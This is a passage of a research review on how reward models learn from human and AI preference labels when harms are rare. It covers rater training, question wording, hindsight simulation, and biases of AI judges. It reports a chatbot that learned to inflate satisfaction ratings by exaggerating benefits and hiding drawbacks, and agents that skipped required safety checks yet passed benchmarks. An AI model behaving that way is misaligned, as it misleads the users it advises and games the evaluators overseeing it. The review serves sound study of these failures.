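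Researchers can train raters without knowing the true reward of the task the raters will label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught raters to calculate either partial return or regret, using a worked example and practice with feedback. The training changed how raters labeled the same game. When they labeled a new spaceship game with different rewards, training in partial return still had an effect, but training in regret did not. Raters trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method, and the researchers suspect they were tired. The control group's labels were also already fairly close to regret, which left less room for improvement.

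Labels that fit the intended model better don't always produce a better reward model. In the original game, labels from raters trained on partial return led to near-optimal policies less often than the control group's labels did. The researchers attribute this to partial return, which can leave the right reward undetermined even when raters follow it well. In the spaceship game, both kinds of training improved the learned reward functions, even though regret training had not measurably shifted the labels.

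Rewording the question takes the least effort of these methods. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved labels slightly toward partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them toward regret, but the change was not statistically significant. Both wordings led to near-optimal policies more often than the control question.

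The last experiment is the most relevant to risk because it added the tunnels with random exits, so a good decision could end badly. Labels again moved slightly toward regret when raters answered the question about decision-making, but the shift was not significant. The reward functions learned from those labels beat the control group's only when there were many labels. Another wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to move raters toward change in expected return. It had no significant effect in that direction and instead significantly moved labels toward regret.

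With 10 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also didn't involve rare harm. Unlike a rater who watches one safe run of the fast car, these raters knew the rules of the tunnels, where every trip had a random result, so they had the information to see that a lucky exit didn't make the decision good.

### Feedback after a simulated consequence

Advice is often hard to rate because its consequences haven't happened yet. *RLHS* argues that this gives a chatbot an incentive to raise people's expectations. If raters judge a conversation as soon as it ends, their rating depends on how well they think things will go, which the chatbot can influence by exaggerating the good points and leaving out the bad ones.

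Its remedy, hindsight simulation, works in four steps:

1. The chatbot gives its advice.
2. A simulated user acts on it.
3. A separate prediction model, called a world model, generates what happens next.
4. The evaluator gives feedback on the conversation, knowing the result.

The chatbot's persuasive wording can't improve the simulated result if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The method can therefore help even when the world model makes mistakes. In one test, a chatbot that used its own small model to simulate results still achieved positive average utility for users.

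The main experiments used a shopping chatbot. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see which of three products had it. Utility was −1 if the customer bought a product without the feature and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a product with the feature, utility was the lowest price among such products divided by the price they paid. A language model stood in for the human evaluators during training.

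With immediate feedback, one chatbot learned to earn near-perfect satisfaction ratings while its average utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight feedback, its ratings were lower but its utility was +0.18. The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
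| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence that seeing a consequence can improve feedback, at least when one simulated purchase always reveals the bad advice. It did here because a television without 8K resolution disappoints every customer who needs 8K.

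But a few simulated outcomes will usually miss a rare harm. Suppose a chatbot can recommend either a safe painkiller or one that works slightly faster but causes serious bleeding in 1 patient in 100. If the evaluator sees one simulated patient for each recommendation, they will prefer the faster drug in 99% of comparisons. The reward model scores the advice rather than the patient's recovery, so it puts the faster drug 4.6 points ahead, the same error as with the reward on actions for the fast car. Even with 10 simulated patients per recommendation, the evaluator would see no bleeding 90% of the time.

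Running the simulation further into the future doesn't solve this. *RLHS* includes a proof that hindsight feedback approaches ideal feedback as the simulation covers more time steps, but the proof bounds only the error from events after the simulation stops. A simulation can follow one patient for 50 years and still leave out the bleeding if that patient is one of the 99 who don't have it.

The method can fail when the simulation leaves something out. In most of the experiments, the evaluator learned only whether the purchased product met the customer's requirement. One chatbot trained this way recommended a suitable $950 dishwasher and didn't mention a suitable one for $770. The customer got the required feature and never found out about the cheaper option, so this kind of feedback did little to train the chatbot to mention it.

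A developer could simulate 1,000 patients per recommendation and tell the evaluator how many had bleeding. If the world model's bleeding rate is accurate, this solves the problem of missing harms, but the evaluator is then reading a stated probability and may give it too much weight.

### Asking about severity and probability separately

All of these displays ask the rater to combine how bad a harm is with how likely it is. A developer can instead ask only about severity, measure the probability in tests, and do the multiplication:

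value of driving fast = (1 − p) × benefit of arriving early − p × cost of a crash

Raters could state amounts of money, as in Whitfill and Slocum's method, or compare a crash with many small delays. They never have to decide how much a 1% chance matters, so their answers aren't affected by crashes missing from the sampled runs or by overweighting small probabilities.

The raters' answers also remain useful when the policy changes. If a crash has a value of −200 and better brakes reduce the crash rate from 1% to 0.3%, the value of driving fast rises from −1.01 to about +0.40. The developer can then update the policy without collecting new labels.

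The probability should usually come from testing, not from raters. Fox and Hadar's participants gave estimates that closely matched the frequencies they had seen, so a rater who has watched 20 safe runs will probably estimate a crash rate near zero. People with relevant expertise may still give useful estimates where there is little test data.

Both numbers have to be fairly accurate, because two small errors in the same direction can reverse the choice just as one larger error can. Severity may be harder to estimate, since people find it difficult to say how many late arrivals are as bad as a death. But a project needs relatively few such answers, so people can spend minutes on each one instead of the few seconds a rater spends on a pair of clips. Like a written description, the formula leaves out any harm that nobody has listed.

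The formula also assumes that raters want the best result on average, which may not be true of everyone. To check, a developer could collect ordinary labels for a few of the same choices and compare them with the formula's answers. If they differ, the developer can show the rater the likely results of 100 trips, 99 early arrivals and one crash, and ask whether they still reject the fast car.

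## When the rater is an AI model

Labeling projects increasingly use a language model as the rater. The model reads two chatbot responses, or two records of an AI agent using software tools to do a task, and picks the better one. The reward model learns from that label as it would from a person's. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) lists preference learning among the production uses of AI judges, and *BabelJudge* (2026) describes picking the better of two transcripts as the standard way to judge agent runs.

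AI raters have their own biases. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trained agents on an AI judge's comparisons of full transcripts, and in one training run the judge picked the first transcript about 60% of the time. Between two equally good transcripts, being first is worth about 0.4 points of score (ln 1.5). Randomizing the order cancels this effect on average, but it would not cancel a bias caused by the display format, because a project normally uses the same format for every pair.

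A developer can show an AI rater either transcripts of sampled runs or a summary with probabilities, as with a human rater. But the AI rater can get through far more runs. A model could read 300 one-line run reports in a single query, while a person would need ten minutes to watch 300 two-second clips. At a crash rate of 1%, those reports would include at least one crash 95% of the time. For the braking fault that occurs on 1 trip in 10,000, the rater would need about 30,000 reports to have the same chance of seeing it.

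### Missing harms and misweighted harms

An AI rater can go wrong because its transcripts leave out a harm or because it gives a harm the wrong weight. The table shows how the two errors combine in the driving example.

| How the rater treats a 1% risk | Given 20 runs without a crash | Given the true 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs it correctly | Fast car at both crash costs (wrong at 200) | Right at both costs |
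| Treats it as 0.2% | Fast car at both costs (wrong at 200) | Fast car at both costs (wrong at 200) |
| Treats it as 4% | Fast car at both costs (wrong at 200) | Cautious car at both costs (wrong at 50) |

When the runs contain no crash, all three raters give the same labels, assuming they judge only from the runs. Better arithmetic doesn't change the labels, because there is no crash to include in the average. A model may have learned that fast cars sometimes kill people, but the runs don't show how often this policy does.

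Querying the model repeatedly doesn't help either. If 50 people each watch their own 20 runs, about nine of them will see a crash, and the disagreement among the 50 may alert the developer. If the developer sends one set of 20 transcripts to a model 50 times, all 50 answers are based on the same 20 runs.

Experiments on factual errors support distinguishing an AI judge's ability from the information it has. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what AI judges could see on seven benchmarks. On one benchmark, the worst judge with the source text scored 0.775, while the best judge without it scored 0.587 (guessing scores 0.5). The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing text. The benchmarks did not involve rare harms.

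### Stated odds and outcome histories

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* is the closest test of how format affects AI models' choices. The researchers gave 20 language models and 360 people the same choices, either as stated probabilities or as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The choices used three pairs of gambles, and each pair appeared once with gains and once with losses.

| Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B |
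|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.0 | 32.6 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

None of these outcomes is rare enough to tell us about catastrophes. The rarest is a 10% chance of losing 7, where the alternative is a possible loss of 4. A list of 20 payoffs has an 88% chance of including a 10% outcome, and a list of 100 almost always will. The study therefore tests how models weigh outcomes that appear in the list, and hardly tests what happens when one is missing.

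The models fell into two groups when the researchers measured how closely each one's choices matched those of a hypothetical player who always takes the option with the higher average payoff. For the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1), the correlation was between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 it was below 0.5, and for people it was 0.14. Comparisons among open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference.

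Switching from stated odds to histories made every leading model less likely to choose the option with the higher average payoff. The shift was moderate for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones, which shifted further when the history contained 20 payoffs instead of 100. Most of the smaller open reasoning models also shifted sharply, so a developer can't assume that a reasoning model will ignore the format. Conversational models were also sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the question involved gains or losses. Asking for a one-sentence reason made most models choose the higher average payoff more often, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of that improvement.

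People moved in the opposite direction and came closer to maximizing their average payoff when they saw histories. The sampled format seems to have reduced one error here without creating the opposite one, which complicates the hypothesis that each format produces its own error. In the researchers' prospect theory fit, people treated a stated 10% chance as about 15% and a 10% chance seen in a history as about 12%. That agrees with the view that much of the human gap comes from overweighting stated odds.

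The evidence for this is thin, though. The uncertainty ranges for both fits include correct weighting. The researchers also chose gambles on which people tend to pass up the option with the higher average payoff, so people who read the odds had a lot of room to improve and little room to get worse.

The fits can't establish whether AI models overweight or underweight small probabilities. For GPT-5.1 reading stated odds, one version of prospect theory gives a weighting parameter of 0.81, which means overweighting, and another gives 1.16, which means underweighting. Both match the model's choices almost perfectly. In a betting task in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), every model tested treated unlikely events as less likely than they were, and did so more than people. A developer who corrected an AI rater's labels with the standard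 formula for human probability weighting could therefore make them worse.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) covers a rarer loss by asking models to choose between a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000 and a sure loss of $5. But the question gives the odds, so it can't show how a model would respond to a record of 1,000 outcomes with one large loss.

### Learning from repeated outcomes

Models can also learn about a gamble by choosing repeatedly and seeing the results. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people each made 100 choices between two options, and saw the payoffs of both after each choice. In one task, which resembles a milder version of the fast car, the gamble paid 1 and the safe option paid 0 in 90% of rounds. In the rest, the gamble lost 10 and the safe option still paid 0, so the gamble averaged −0.1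 per round.

People took the gamble 71% of the time. The models took it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how the prompt presented past rounds. When the rare event was a gain of 10 and the gamble was the better choice on average, people took it 28% of the time and the models 14% to 49%. So the models also underweighted rare events, usually more than people did.

They did so for a different reason. After the large loss, the models mostly avoided the gamble for one round and then went back to it. People instead showed the delayed reaction that Erev describes. A surprise also made people, but not the models, more likely to switch, even when it confirmed their last choice. People who had played safe and seen the gamble lose 10 took the gamble in the next round 58% of the time, compared with 48% after seeing it win.

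The rule "choose whatever paid more last time" matched 81% to 98% of the models' choices in this task, compared with 67% of people's. The models stayed close to the rule even when every prompt listed all the earlier rounds. A rater that followed it would judge a long record by its last run alone, so showing it more runs would achieve little. In a panel of 100 runs read in order, the crash would probably affect the label only if it came near the end.

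These were small, inexpensive models from 2024, and the newest models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* date from 2025. More recent models may behave differently. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on a choice between two software tools. In a log of at least 180 runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. The models then learned that the better tool had just failed by chance. With an irrelevant note in memory, they switched to the worse tool in only 0.4% of cases.

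These models reacted much less to the latest outcome than the 2024 models did, although the log gave them the totals, which the older models had to work out from individual rounds. When a model had first written down a lesson from the failure and had that lesson in memory, the share of choices for the worse tool rose to 11.6%. Six of the models accounted for most of the effect, while the three Claude and two GPT models showed little or none. The share fell to 7.5% when the model was told, before it wrote the lesson, that a single outcome doesn't show whether a decision was right.

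When the worse tool succeeded by luck, there was almost no such effect. This is mildly reassuring for the fast car, whose typical run is a lucky success. But the better tool failed at least 7% of the time, so the log always contained failures, and Nakayashiki did not test a harm that was missing from the log.

### Agent runs that break a rule and end well

Agents often skip a safety check and still finish the task. *PolicyGuide* (2026) calls this a near miss and measures it in simulated customer service. In runs that passed the benchmark, a standard agent had skipped a required check before 25.4% of its changes to airline records and 47.6% of its changes to retail orders. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for tasks that agents complete by violating procedure, and proposes disqualifying them. In coding, *AgentLens* (2026) found "lucky passes", in which an agent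 reached a correct result through a poor process, for example by repeating similar attempts until one worked.

An AI judge may reward risky runs that end well. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" as a known bias, in which a judge ignores faulty steps and looks only at whether the final result is correct. This resembles outcome bias in people. Nakayashiki also cites a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues in which knowing the outcome shifted language models' judgments of legal responsibility much more than people's.

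In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested what a judge needs to see. He built a simulated support desk with a written procedure and inserted single faults into correct runs. One fault was issuing a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. The customer might still get the right amount, and the agent's final reply was the same as in the correct run.

A 14-billion-parameter judge given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in each of the four types that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all of those faults and none of 100 correct runs. When it was given every step but told to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and correct runs fell from 100 to 69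 percentage points, so the wording of the question mattered even when the judge had all the evidence.

The judge succeeded because the procedure stated which checks were required, so the judge didn't have to estimate how often a skipped check leads to a wrong refund. A rater that applies a rule against fast driving in the same way would always prefer the cautious car, which is right when the penalty for a crash is 200 and wrong when it is 50.

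Developers also differ in how they want a judge to treat a risk that caused no harm. Suppose a robot passes dangerously close to a person without touching them. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) counts an action as unsafe only if it produces a concrete harm, so this run would pass. *LEASH* (2026), on robot safety, gives actual harm and likely harm the same label, so the run would fail if a collision had been likely without intervention. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a run as unsafe if any action the agent carried out breaks a safety criterion, so the verdict would depend on whether a criterion covers close passes. The judge's prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) warns against flagging harmless read-only operations merely because harm is conceivable.

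The rule in *LEASH* uses likelihood only to decide whether a situation counts as potential harm. It doesn't grade the risk further, because judging how close each run came to damage is subjective and leads to inconsistent labels. An arm about to hit a person therefore gets the same label as one that has struck a tabletop. A maneuver that injures someone once in a thousand attempts is unlikely to cause damage, so a safe run of it would not count as potential harm. A reward model trained on such labels can learn to avoid likely harms but would learn little about rare ones.

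A judge that reads a full transcript can also miss harm that did happen. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) kept the judge model and the definition of harm fixed and changed only what the judge could inspect. In two test environments, a judge that read the transcript found 53% of confirmed harms. Adding the verdicts of a second judge, which inspected the files and records the agent left behind, raised this to 94%. For example, an agent's email to a work group may look routine in the transcript, while the membership list shows that the group includes an outsider.

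As of December 2026, no published study appears to have shown AI judges the same agent behavior both as transcripts and as stated failure rates. The agent studies change which part of a run a judge can see, and the gambling studies change the format but use abstract payoffs. One result suggests that a number shown beside a transcript could strongly affect an AI judge's rating. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), AI judges checked a database transfer and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. A judge that had first received a false warning from a supposed expert still failed the run, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99. An AI rater may likewise give a developer's incorrect crash rate more weight than the runs it is shown.
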